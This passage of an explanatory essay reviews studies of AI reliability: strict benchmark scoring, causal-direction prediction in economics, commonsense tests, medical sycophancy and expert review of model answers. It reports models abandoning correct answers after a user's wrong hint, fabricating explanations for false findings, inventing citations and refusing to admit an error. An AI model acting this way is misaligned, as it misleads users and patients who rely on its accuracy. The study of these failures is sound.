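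The filter makes the exam harder than a random set of easy questions, but less so than it may seem. Five models with four tries each have 20 chances to fail, so even if every model were wrong only once in a hundred tries, a question would have an 18% chance of getting through. The scores therefore don't measure the error rate on easy questions in general, but the exam does include questions that models usually answer correctly.

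The scoring builds on two older measures. If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}4 = 1-(1-p)^4 \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^4 = p^4$$

If a model has a $p = 0.9$ chance of answering a question correctly on each independent try, it has a 99.99% chance of being right at least once in four tries and a 65.6% chance of being right all four times. The same model can therefore look almost perfect or mediocre, depending on the measure.

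Kelly and colleagues' headline score, family pass⁴, requires a model to succeed "across both repeated runs and closely related variants". In other words, it has to answer all four prompts in a family correctly in all four runs, which is 16 correct answers out of 16. If $p_1$ to $p_4$ are its chances on the four prompts, the score for the family is

$$p_1^4 \, p_2^4 \, p_3^4 \, p_4^4$$

and the exam score is the average over families. The published results fit this reading better than a looser one that asks for only one answer to each variant. A model that is wrong on at most 4.5% of single tries could then fail at most 18% of families, but one of the top five failed 19.5%.

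The team tested 18 models. The top five were right on 96% to 98% of single tries and scored 100% on the lenient family measure, which needs only one success in four tries. On the strict measure, the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, while the weakest model in the team's main comparison scored 18.6%. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra came first. No Google model topped the list (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*), so the exam doesn't seem to favour its makers.

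The top models' errors must be concentrated in a few families, where roughly one answer in five is wrong. If a model were right 97% of the time on every prompt, it would get all 16 answers right in only about 61% of families, far below the 85.8% that the top five averaged.

A majority vote over repeated runs would correct most of these errors if each of the four prompts fails in one run out of five, but not if one prompt accounts for nearly all of them. A company that plans to rely on repeated runs should look at the results for each prompt separately, because the average over all four can be the same in both cases.

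### What the exam says about common sense

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols, as one would expect if the model had misread the picture. One of the published examples asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Answering it takes careful looking but hardly any knowledge of how the world works.

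Kelly and colleagues labelled only 16 of the 544 prompts as commonsense and physical reasoning, and eight more as reasoning about causes and hypothetical cases. By comparison, 52 prompts test whether a model can follow a strict instruction that goes against its usual way of answering, and 32 test whether it can manipulate symbols by rule. The 16 commonsense prompts form four families, so the result on one family would change a common-sense score by 25 points.

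The exam is therefore good evidence that models in November 2026 were still unreliable on some easy tasks. It is poor evidence that the cause was a lack of common sense, and it can't show that models have enough common sense, since it hardly tests for it. SimpleBench and CORE-100 are more informative about common sense, and the best models scored about as well as people on both.

The remaining errors seem to come more from inconsistency than from a lack of knowledge. A model that answers a question correctly three times out of four has the knowledge and skill to do so but doesn't always apply them. Reviewers therefore can't tell from a few correct answers which tasks are safe to leave unchecked.

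### Where people fail too

Most of these tests assume that people would get nearly everything right. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested this assumption in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* by giving 142 people and 46 language models the same short descriptions of everyday events, each with two possible completions. In one, coffee is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the coffee gets warmer or colder.

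People were right 71% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%. Gemma-4-12b, a small open model from Google, scored only 61%, but its pattern of strengths and weaknesses was the closest to people's, with a correlation of 0.89 across 22 combinations of topic and question format. For example, both people and models did better with compass directions when the landmark was a distant city than when it was a painting, although the geometry is the same.

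Inattention doesn't explain most of the human errors. In a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong once were 3.84 times as likely to get it wrong again, and some defended their wrong answers.

The two psychologists also examined the models' attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens. Some heads responded mainly to content, such as whether the landmark was a painting or a mountain, and others responded to structure, such as whether it was north or south. Switching off the content heads made the models' answers much less like people's, while switching off the structure heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. The experiment supports this more directly for models, because it included no equivalent intervention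 in people.

Some of the human "errors" may also come from the questions. 79% of people said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. Hardly anyone believes that a stove heats stew from across the room, so readers probably assumed that the stove was there to heat the stew, because people usually mention a stove for a reason.

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found that people and models tended to make errors on the same items in a different task. Each of the 160 items gives the beginning and end of a short story and two explanations of what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance. The 120 participants were right 78.8% of the time overall.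 They were right 84.6% of the time on items that at least three quarters of the eight models got right, but only 48.7% of the time on items that at least three quarters of the models got wrong.

Since 48.7% is about what guessing would give, some of these items may have no clear answer. The dataset's pairs of explanations were also selected, with the help of an older language model, to be hard to tell apart. Even so, the two studies weaken the contrast between people who have common sense and machines that lack it. On several tests given to both, ordinary people made many mistakes, often on the same items as the models. The contrast is weakest for models of middling ability, because the strongest models in Studdiford and Lupyan's study resembled people less and avoided mistakes that people often made.

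Shared errors also make people less useful as checkers. Arthur's items have two options, so a person and a model that both get an item wrong give the same answer. People were wrong on about 21% of all items, but on about 52% of those that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong. People answering separately therefore disagreed with just under half of DeepSeek-R1's mistakes, compared with the nearly four in five expected if human and model errors were unrelated. Attentive adults may thus miss many of a model's mistakes on questions like these, even though the questions require no special knowledge. They should do much better with miscounted mugs, where they can look at the picture and count again.

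## Errors of direction and size in specialist questions

The raters behind CORE-100 could judge everyday requirements, but not questions that only a specialist can answer. Such questions are routine in economics and medicine, and many are about the direction of an effect, such as whether a policy will raise or lower employment.

The direction of an effect can be hard to get right, even with so few possible answers, because the same cause can have opposite effects in different settings. If a government raises the minimum wage, employers who compete for workers may hire fewer of them. But if one employer dominates a town and has kept wages low, a higher minimum can raise employment by attracting people who had not thought the job worth taking.

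The usual direction of an effect is also the one reported most often, which biases a model towards predicting it. If nine in ten studies report that a policy lowered employment, a model that matches those frequencies starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a fall, and the details of the setting have to outweigh those odds. Reporting bias may increase them further, since people are less likely to write about a policy that had no effect.

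### Predicting what a study found

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) turned published research into a test of this. Language models extracted 10,490 findings from 2,595 working papers of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, that had later appeared in eight leading economics and finance journals. Each finding names a cause, an outcome and a setting, and is labelled positive, negative, no significant effect, or mixed. Other models filtered out weak extractions. Three economists checked a sample and approved 86.6% of the findings in it that had passed the filter.

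In the first of the benchmark's three tasks, the model is given a description of a setting and must predict the effect that the study reported. One item describes American data from 1981 to 2008, with a government that borrows to pay for extra spending and a central bank that accommodates it. The model must predict how the extra spending affects total output. GPT-5.2 predicted that output rises, because the spending adds to demand.

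The second task adds the result of a related study, which in this case found that government spending raised output in American data from 1955 to 2014. GPT-5.2 again predicted a rise, though a model could give this answer just by copying the study's result.

The third task gave a false, negative result for the same earlier study. GPT-5.2 still predicted a rise, but it treated the false result as real and made up a reason for it. It attributed the negative effect to the study's emphasis on conditions in which monetary policy offset the spending. This explanation would have given readers a false belief about the earlier study, even though the model's prediction had not changed.

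In the version of October 2026, 19 models took the test:

| | One setting (economics) | With a related finding | Related finding has a different sign | With a false finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 90.6% | 80.6% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.4% | 79.3% | 66.1% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.9% | 76.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 64.6% | 33.9% | 40.4% |
| Average of 19 models | 69.0% | 74.8% | 44.3% | 58.7% |
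| Copying the sign supplied | – | 70.1% | 0% | 10.0% |

On the second task, the average model scored less than five points higher than a program that only copies the sign from the earlier study, and GPT-4o scored lower than the program. The models were correct about 88% of the time when the two studies had the same sign, twice as often as when the signs differed.

The earlier finding caused part of that gap. On the pairs with different signs, the models scored 11.5 points higher when they saw only the target study. They were still right only about 56% of the time, so these cases were hard even without the earlier finding.

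Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than the average, so the average is a poor guide to the best models. It may have remembered some of the studies, because it could name the title, an author and the journal from the description alone for 78% of a sample of 68 items. But the items it recognised were not the ones it tended to get right, and it still scored 82.2% on 101 pairs whose target papers came out after August 2025.

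An earlier version of the paper, with 18 models and different pairs, reported a higher best score in a single setting (88%) but worse results elsewhere. Commercial models scored 73.9% overall and 41.3% when the signs differed, compared with 77.9% and 50.7% in the new version.

The models did worst on studies that found no significant effect. Averaged over the tasks, they identified 19.2% of these (9.5% in the earlier version), compared with 77.6% of positive effects and 64.0% of negative ones. Random guessing among the four labels would have identified 25%. This looks like the models' tilt towards what people write about, but the label also depends on how much data the researchers had. A small study can miss a real effect by chance, and a description of the setting may give no sign of that.

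Economists weren't clearly better than the models. Three economists, including two of the paper's authors, answered ten questions per task. When the signs differed, they were right 47.2% of the time, compared with 36.3% for the commercial models on the same questions. But they scored 35.6% on the economics questions in the first task, where the models scored 55.8%, and 23.3% with a false finding, where the models scored 50.3%. Ten questions each are too few to rank people against models, but the results suggest that being an economist isn't enough to know the sign of an effect in an unfamiliar setting.

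### Whether the right direction is already inside the model

A model that gives the wrong direction may still have computed the right one. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, tested open models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and DeepSeek families on 80 yes-or-no questions whose premises contradict common knowledge, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a linear probe on the models' internal activity, using only questions that agree with common knowledge, then applied it to these 80. In every model, the probe recovered the answer that the premises support with at least 96.9% accuracy. The models' own answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time.

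Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the right direction but revert to common sense when they answer. The claim about reverting doesn't fit their numbers well. The right answer to every question contradicts common sense, so a model that always reverted would score close to zero. Some of the models may instead have favoured one word. The right answer was "yes" for 47.5% of the questions, so always answering "yes" would score 47.5%, exactly what the DeepSeek model scored, and always answering "no" would score 52.5%, the highest score any of the models reached.

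The evidence that the direction is there at all is better, but not conclusive. When Ding and Zhang removed the relevant direction from the activity of a 7-billion-parameter model, the difference between its predictions for a question and for the same question with cause and effect swapped shrank by 96%. The model therefore uses this signal for something, although strengthening it didn't reliably change the model's answers. The probe also did almost as well on a model with half a billion parameters as on one with 72 billion. It would be surprising if such a small model solved nearly every problem internally, so the probe may be detecting something simpler than a finished answer. Ding and Zhang ran controls with matched wording that they believe rule this out.

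All these models are old and had to answer immediately. The study is a reason not to treat a wrong "yes" as proof that the model lacks the knowledge, but it can't show how often a current model works out the right direction and then gives the wrong one.

### When a name outweighs the data

Sometimes the prompt contains the evidence for the right direction, but the model relies on a name instead. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on invented data about a drink and people's health. The drink was called HealthPlus in some versions and UltraSugar in others. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that HealthPlus was good for people and UltraSugar was bad for them, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ignored both the name and the data, and called the drink beneficial in all four versions. Each model was therefore right in two of the four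 versions.

Data can also point the wrong way if the analyst makes the wrong comparison. Du and colleagues' benchmark includes Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses once the data are split into groups. In this made-up example, a treatment appears to help:

| | Recovered with treatment | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 680 of 800 (85%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Older patients | 80 of 200 (40%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
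| Everyone | 760 of 1,000 (76%) | 580 of 1,000 (58%) |

The treatment made recovery less likely in both age groups. It looks helpful overall because most of the people who took it were young, and young people usually recovered anyway. A model that compares only the totals gets the direction of the effect wrong.

Du and colleagues found that all ten models they tested gave more reliable answers when they could write and run code for the analysis. But code only computes the comparison it is written to compute. Someone still has to realise that age matters, and in other datasets splitting the data by the wrong variable can create a false effect.

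### Following the user's hint

A user can also mislead a model. Perry, Kalva and colleagues tested two general-purpose models on orthopaedic questions in a study for the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*. According to RYOrtho, an orthopaedics news site, the models answered 78% of questions correctly without a hint and 48% when the user suggested a wrong answer.

With correct hints, the models scored 71%, not significantly different from their score without hints. If they had simply deferred to the user, correct hints should have raised the score. RYOrtho also reports a "sycophancy error rate" of 52%, where sycophancy means agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy. That figure seems to be the share of all answers that were wrong after a bad hint, including questions the models would have missed anyway, so the 30-point fall is a better measure of the harm.

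*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* includes a stricter measure, called regressive sycophancy, which covers only cases in which the model gives the right diagnosis to a neutral question but adopts a specific wrong diagnosis when the prompt suggests it. This separates errors caused by the suggestion from errors caused by missing knowledge. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* reports that GPT-4 and similar tools complied with illogical medical requests even though they had the information needed to object.

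Perry and colleagues also put false information into the prompts. The models corrected 97% of the distorted statistics but repeated 99% of the false attributions. A user who sees a model correct a number may well assume it has also checked the name next to it, but these results suggest that assumption would be wrong.

Giving way to the user can help or harm, depending on whether the user is right. The tendency that lets a surgeon correct a model also lets a worried patient talk it into a mistake. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics and medical advice, and found that user pushback turned a right answer wrong in 14.7% of cases and a wrong answer right in 43.5%.

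### Advice that skips the doubts

A request for help with a decision can also carry a suggestion, because it implies that there is something to do. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) on six business scenarios in which the evidence didn't support a causal claim. In one, companies that had adopted AI had labour costs 15% lower on average than companies that hadn't. The two groups may have differed in size and industry, so AI may not have caused the difference in costs.

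Okumura counted a response as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation. When the prompt asked for an academic examination of the data "from the perspective of causal relationships", between 92% and 100% of each model's responses were cautious, compared with between 7% and 18% when it asked what management should do. Nearly all of the cautious responses to the management prompts came from one scenario, whose prompt asked how to judge the matter. The prompts in the other five scenarios asked for a proposal or a way to present one, and only one of the 200 responses to them was cautious.

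The academic prompt told the models to think about causation and the business prompt didn't, so the difference in their results is better evidence that models don't raise these doubts without being asked than that a business setting suppresses them. Another weakness is that Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the responses, including its own, although Okumura agreed with 90% of its scores in a blind check of 50.

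When a follow-up asked the models to reconsider the judgement "from the perspective of causal relationships", between 73% and 100% of responses showed the missing caution. A manager with no training in statistics could send that message, but would first have to suspect a problem, and a confidently worded plan gives little reason to suspect one.

### Sound form, wrong answer

Irrelevant information can mislead a model even if it suggests no particular answer. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models an exam of 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. In half of the runs, the problem included a short passage that looked relevant but did not affect the solution. Each model answered every version five times.

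The models got 58.7% of the ordinary problems right. The extra passage lowered their accuracy by 12.3 points overall and reduced it for 37 of the 38 models. Models that reason by default scored higher both with and without the passage but lost about as much accuracy, 11.4 points compared with 13.9 for models with no reasoning mode.

The damage would have been hard to see without a verified solution. Among responses to prompts that asked for an explanation, the share with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%. But the share that included an explanation stayed at about 93%, and the share whose answer followed from the reasoning shown stayed at about 85%. A reader who checks only whether the answer follows from the reasoning would accept most of the wrong answers.

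Akimitsu's claim that the damage is worst where models are most confident is less secure. The passage lowered scores by 17.6 points on the problems the models rated easiest and by 6.1 on those they rated hardest. But the models never solved 42% of the hardest problems even without the passage, so their scores on those could not fall. Once Akimitsu removed the problems a model never solved, the link between rated difficulty and damage was only marginally significant. The phrase "more confident" in the title is based on the models rating the altered problems 0.18 points easier on a ten-point scale, which is also a marginal result.

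### How large the errors can be

A model can get the direction of an effect right and still be badly wrong about its size. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, measured this with a 2016 statistics competition. Each entrant had to write one program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets, without seeing them beforehand. The organisers had generated the outcomes, so they knew the true effects. Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2 twenty times and compared its scripts with the entries from teams of PhD-level statisticians.

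Their main measure was the root mean squared error:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{7700}\sum_{i=1}^{7700}\left(\frac{\hat{\tau}_i-\tau_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}$$

Here $\hat{\tau}_i$ is the estimated effect in dataset $i$, $\tau_i$ is the true effect, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which puts all the datasets on the same scale. Researchers often call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large.

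Three of the twenty scripts failed to run. Another five had errors of about 3, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion standard deviations. The human entries' errors varied by only about 0.03. Because the root-mean-square error (RMSE) squares each error, a few terrible estimates can dominate the result. A script that was exactly right on 7,699 datasets and off by 1,000 standard deviations on the last would have an RMSE of 11.4. The measure therefore reflects how badly a script can fail, but not how many datasets it fails on.

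All five of these scripts implemented a particular weighting method from scratch, and did so incorrectly. Eight others used an existing software package for a different method, and their errors were comparable to those of the middling human entries. No script matched the best human entries, although the competition was ten years old. The comparison somewhat favours the people, who had presumably tested their programs before entering them, whereas the researchers ran every Codex script as the model wrote it. Codex 5.2 is also well behind the models of December 2026.

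The most extreme of these errors are the least dangerous, because anyone who looks at an estimate of a hundred billion standard deviations will see that it is wrong. The eight better scripts had a less visible fault. Each estimate came with a range that should contain the true effect 95% of the time, but these ranges contained it less often than those of most human entries, even though the scripts' ranges were wider. A manager would see a plausible estimate and margin of error, while a statistician could find the fault by running the script on data with a known answer.

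### Which failures a layperson could notice

A wrong answer to a specialist question can come from missing knowledge, from poor use of the context, or from giving in to a suggestion. The answer itself rarely reveals which, but asking again in a different way can help:

| Failure | How to check for it | What a layperson can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Ask for the deciding fact on its own | Little, unless they can look the fact up |
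| Poor use of context | Change a name or remove a passage that shouldn't matter | If the answer changes, it is unreliable |
| Giving in to a suggestion | Ask in a new conversation without the hint | If the answer changes, it depended on the hint |

The last check is the easiest for a layperson, who only has to leave out their own opinion. It would probably expose many of the errors in the orthopaedic study. The check on context takes more knowledge, because a person who can't solve Akimitsu's problems may not know which passage to remove, even though anyone can see that a drink's name shouldn't decide whether it is healthy.

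Neither check shows which of two answers is right. An answer may change for good reason, because a hint can contain real information. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, for example when it always predicts the usual effect of a policy and the local market is unusual. Correcting that error takes someone who knows the market or has read the right study. The economists' scores on EconCausal suggest that general training in economics is a poor substitute for such specific knowledge.

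## What domain experts know that text does not record

The economists who took the EconCausal test had the right general training but often didn't know the particular setting a question was about. An expert can have several advantages over a language model, which call for different kinds of help. Experts may have skills that nobody has put into words, or know local facts that are missing from the prompt. They may also have seen how earlier decisions turned out, and know what to ask before giving an answer.

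### Four advantages an expert may have

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge by saying that we can know more than we can tell. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives an example from the early days of the TEA laser, which runs on pulses of high voltage. Many scientists built one from circuit diagrams and put the capacitor, which was about the size of a car battery, on the bench, and their lasers didn't work. Groups with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the top electrode. This kept the connecting lead short and so gave it low inductance, which is the property that opposes rapid changes in current. Newcomers could copy the arrangement without knowing why it mattered, and the explanation became widely understood only later.

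Local facts are different, because someone could easily write them down. *Notes on a World with Generative AI* (Askitas, 2025) compares a language model to a program that forecasts Volkswagen's share price during the years when the company was secretly cheating in emissions tests. The program could not have foreseen the crash that followed the disclosure in 2015, because its data contained no trace of the cause. An experienced car analyst without inside information would have missed it too. When a model lacks a local fact, someone who knows it can add it to the prompt, and that person need not be an expert.

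Experience of how things turned out is harder to pass on. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists and engineers at NASA checked a model's answers about their own papers. One question was how a team had tested a microphone array before putting it into use. The model's answer was accurate but left out the main test. The expert objected because most of the lessons about improving the array had come from that testing. People learn this kind of thing from experience only if they find out the results, so years in a job are a poor measure of this knowledge.

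In the same study, experts asked the model to confirm or deny a fact in only nine of their 188 questions. They probed a paper's assumptions, biases or justification in 29 and asked about the choice of methods in 28. This is weak evidence that experts ask better questions than other people, since the researchers had asked for probing questions and didn't collect any from laypeople.

### Learning by living among practitioners

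The sociologist Harry Collins makes the best-developed argument that a model can't get expertise from text alone. In his view, knowledge belongs to groups, and people acquire it by being socialised into them. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) describes three stages of this socialisation. People learn to speak and pick up moral concepts in the family, learn to write and meet basic technical ideas at school, and later learn a specialist language and skills from the members of a profession. An LLM's training starts most of the way through the school stage and draws on the internet, where outlying opinions appear alongside accepted ones.

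Small groups protect newcomers from this confusion. Parents consistently call a rattle a rattle, and Collins speculates that a child gets its first idea of truth from this consistency. Research groups control who joins their discussions. Collins offers no experimental evidence for the point about children, but he has studied research groups closely and spent 45 years among physicists who look for gravitational waves.

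He once sent some of these physicists a paper that challenged the standard design of their detectors. The author was a physics professor, and one reader called the paper "professionally done". None of them followed it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had few scientific achievements, and the paper and journal relied on a small circle of people who cited one another. The physicists also recognised its style from a familiar kind of attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that people learn to make such judgements mostly through conversation in closed groups, which LLMs can't join.

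The example shows how physicists decide what to ignore, but it doesn't show that a model would decide differently. Anyone can look up an author's record and citations, and Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources. They don't report asking a model to judge the paper. They object that physicists wouldn't want to replace their sense of what is relevant with a statistical measure, which would reject every radical new idea along with the bad ones.

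Researchers tested models on a new version of the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, one of three boxes holds a car and the other two hold goats. A contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat. Switching to box B raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models tested in April 2025 recommended switching. All ten people whose answers the researchers kept considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. For such a survivor, staying with box A is better because it has a 2/3 chance of holding a goat.

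The contrast is striking, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers had just explained the original puzzle to the people, which may have drawn their attention to what was new, and they dropped four of the 14 replies. The question also tests for an unstated everyday requirement, so the result provides little evidence about professional expertise.

Collins and Thorne draw a much broader conclusion, that LLMs fail on new kinds of questions until people have discussed them in writing. Their paper contains a counterexample. In 2023, ChatGPT recommended switching even when the boxes had glass doors, and it later learned to answer correctly, perhaps because people had discussed the mistake online. Collins then invented a version in which the doors were opaque but the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT answered this version correctly too, which Collins and Thorne call "a puzzle".

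The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a bigger problem for the claim. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, as Williams reported, although nobody had written down a solution in the 167 years since Riemann posed it. Collins and Thorne accept that machines can contribute to fields where everyone agrees on the procedures, and mathematics with a proof-checker is arguably such a field. Their argument is stronger for questions with no agreed procedure, such as which unorthodox idea deserves a month of someone's time.

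Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) summarises a classification of 13 kinds of LLM failure, also by Collins, Thorne and two colleagues. Three are failures of reflexivity (assessing what you know before you make a claim), four concern how models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. The group traces all 13 to where models get their information. It argues that people learn from an early age when evidence is sufficient and when to admit uncertainty, whereas LLMs have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer with or without a reliable basis.

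The classification gives an example of each kind of failure, so it is a useful checklist, but it doesn't measure how often current models fail in these ways. The response imperative also doesn't have to be permanent. For example, the K2 Team trained a copy of its model to decline questions when it should.

### What models can learn without joining the group

Collins's own experience is good evidence that language can carry a great deal of expertise. He is not a physicist, but after talking with gravitational-wave physicists for a long time, he twice passed a test in which he had to answer questions as if he were one. He calls this ability interactional expertise, and holds that thorough immersion in a group's language can substitute for practising its skills. If so, a model doesn't need hands or a laboratory to learn much of what experts know.

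Collins and Thorne reply that the immersion has to be in the right conversations, and that even Collins lacked the general apprenticeship in physics that the people he studied had. But they expect models to handle speech well enough to learn from such conversations. The remaining obstacle is access, which a laboratory could provide by recording its meetings and giving a model the transcripts, if its members agreed.

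Much tacit knowledge eventually gets written down, as the laser builders' did, so a model trained today can read about inductance and short leads. But people develop new tacit knowledge as they try new things. The gap between what experts know and what text records should therefore be widest in young or fast-changing fields, and in workplaces where nobody writes up what they have learned.

Experts can also pass on this knowledge by rating a model's answers. Collins describes training on human ratings as "retrospective socialisation", in which adults correct a model that was not socialised as a child is. He considers it a poor substitute for that upbringing, partly because AI companies decide whose judgement counts. Ratings can still train a model to produce answers that experts prefer, even when the experts can't fully explain why they prefer them.

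### How expert knowledge enters a system before anyone uses it

Experts can help define a system's task, write reference answers, set grading criteria and collect cases that make the system fail. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025 to see how this works in practice. The team was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching, with help from the university's own teaching consultants. At almost every stage, it had to settle for less expert involvement than it wanted:

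| What the team wanted | What it did |
|---|---|
| Recordings of real consultations | Had 18 experts type replies to a simulated lecturer, which produced over 130 dialogues |
| Enough expert dialogues to train the model | Generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues modelled on the expert ones |
| Grading criteria based on expert judgement | Drafted the criteria itself, then had experts revise them in three 90-minute workshops |
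| Expert ratings of the chatbot's answers | Relied mainly on developers and a second LLM |

The team gave up on recording real consultations because recording might have discouraged lecturers from coming and damaged their trust. One consultant explained that lecturers sometimes arrive in a vulnerable position and need to be sure that asking for help won't harm their careers. So what experts say in these meetings never becomes training text, although it would be easy to record.

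Experts felt that their short typed replies didn't convey their reasoning, and one could manage only two or three dialogues at a time before the questions became repetitive. The same expert was uneasy about giving "tips and tricks" to a system that might take over the job. That concern gives experts a reason to hold some knowledge back. The team then trained the chatbot on the synthetic dialogues without checking them first.

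In the workshops, experts kept judging the chatbot when they were supposed to be judging the criteria. They also couldn't see how a change in wording would affect the second LLM's scores, so they made mostly minor edits. One developer guessed that expert input would improve the criteria from six out of ten to nine, but the study didn't measure whether the experts' work made the chatbot better.

When the experts found rating whole conversations too tedious, the developers took over, believing they had learned how the experts would judge. They adjusted the second LLM's instructions until its rankings came closer to the human ones. They also discussed dropping criteria on which most answers scored perfectly, because these didn't help tell two models apart. That makes sense for choosing between models but is risky for deciding whether a chatbot is safe to use, since a requirement still matters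 even if both models usually meet it.

Other projects give experts a larger role. *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)* describes MoReBench, a test from October 2025. More than 50 experts in moral philosophy wrote its criteria, between 20 and 49 for each dilemma. The criteria include whether a model has identified the people affected. Such criteria can be used to grade reasoning where there is no single right answer, but they can only include what the experts thought of and could put into words.

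Experts can also produce worked solutions with the errors marked. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) uses such solutions in medicine, mathematics and science to test whether models can find and describe a flaw. The results suggest that models of early 2025 missed some errors in science and mathematics that they could find when given the correct solution. One expert-written solution may therefore help a model check many answers to the same problem. This approach is less useful for new problems that nobody has solved yet.

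### What authors noticed in answers about their own papers

Martin-Boyle and colleagues studied experts who asked an AI system about papers they had written themselves, and few people know a paper better than its author. The system retrieved passages from the papers and passed them to Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023 that could run on the researchers' own computers. In the first part of the study, two experts wrote 68 questions and commented on the answers, and a language-model developer assessed the same answers.

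Their comments produced 49 different labels. The experts and the developer shared 20, while 15 came only from the experts and 14 only from the developer. These figures count kinds of comment, not errors, and some labels, such as "accurate", are neutral or positive. They show that the two groups looked for different things, but not that the experts found more mistakes.

Some of the mistakes would have been very hard for an outsider to spot. When asked about "BVI noise", the model expanded the abbreviation as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of blade-vortex interaction, and built the rest of its explanation on that error. The explanation was consistent, so a reader had to know the term to see that it was wrong. Other mistakes were much easier to spot. When one expert asked how diffractive optics are made, the model described their properties and uses. Most of the description was true, but even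 an outsider could have seen that it didn't answer the question.

In the second part, ten more experts each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers. They first commented freely on the answers, then went through a checklist of 34 questions based on the errors from the first part. All ten found incorrect and incomplete answers without the checklist, but only one set out to check whether the citations were correct. Another noticed a citation error because it involved their own name.

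According to the study's table of errors, one expert found invented citation details before using the checklist and eight found them with it, though the text names only five of the eight. The experts always reviewed the answers without the checklist first, so taking a second look may explain part of the increase. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because they found few new errors of most other kinds the second time.

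A study of ten experts and one old model is too small to estimate how often reviewers miss invented citations, and current models may invent fewer of them. The more useful result is that the experts noticed subtle misreadings of their work but mostly overlooked false references, which a program could find by searching a library database. The researchers suggest automating such checks and leaving experts to judge whether an answer has missed a paper's main point. The experts also found the full checklist tiring, which is another reason to remove its routine items.

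### Whether experts catch more errors than laypeople

A good comparison would give experts and laypeople the same answers to check, some with known errors, and count the errors each group caught and the correct answers it rejected. Several studies address related questions but do not make this comparison.

In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, patients rated ChatGPT's answers about inflammatory bowel disease as similar in accuracy to medical experts' answers. The researchers think this was partly because chatbots present errors so convincingly. Some of ChatGPT's errors were serious. For example, it mistook the names of common drugs for the scientific names of mosquitoes and did not acknowledge the mistake when challenged. But the ratings alone don't show how many errors the patients missed, because similar ratings would be reasonable if most of ChatGPT's answers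 were about as accurate as the experts'.

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* also compared people with different levels of experience, but on a different task. Evaluators read answers to questions about drug treatment and judged whether a chatbot had written them. A beginner recognised 69 of the 70 chatbot answers, while an advanced evaluator and an expert recognised all 70. They may have recognised the chatbot's answers by their length, since these had a median of 186 words and the physicians' had 77. People can also recognise a chatbot's style without knowing whether its advice is right.

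Experts don't always agree on what counts as a serious error. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review, cites a study in which evaluators agreed only moderately on what kind of error a medical answer contained and how dangerous it was. A comparison that treats one expert's opinion as the truth would count some reasonable disagreements as mistakes. For the same reason, the medical baseline in *FindTheFlaws*, which comes from a single clinician, is a rough guide to what clinicians in general can do.

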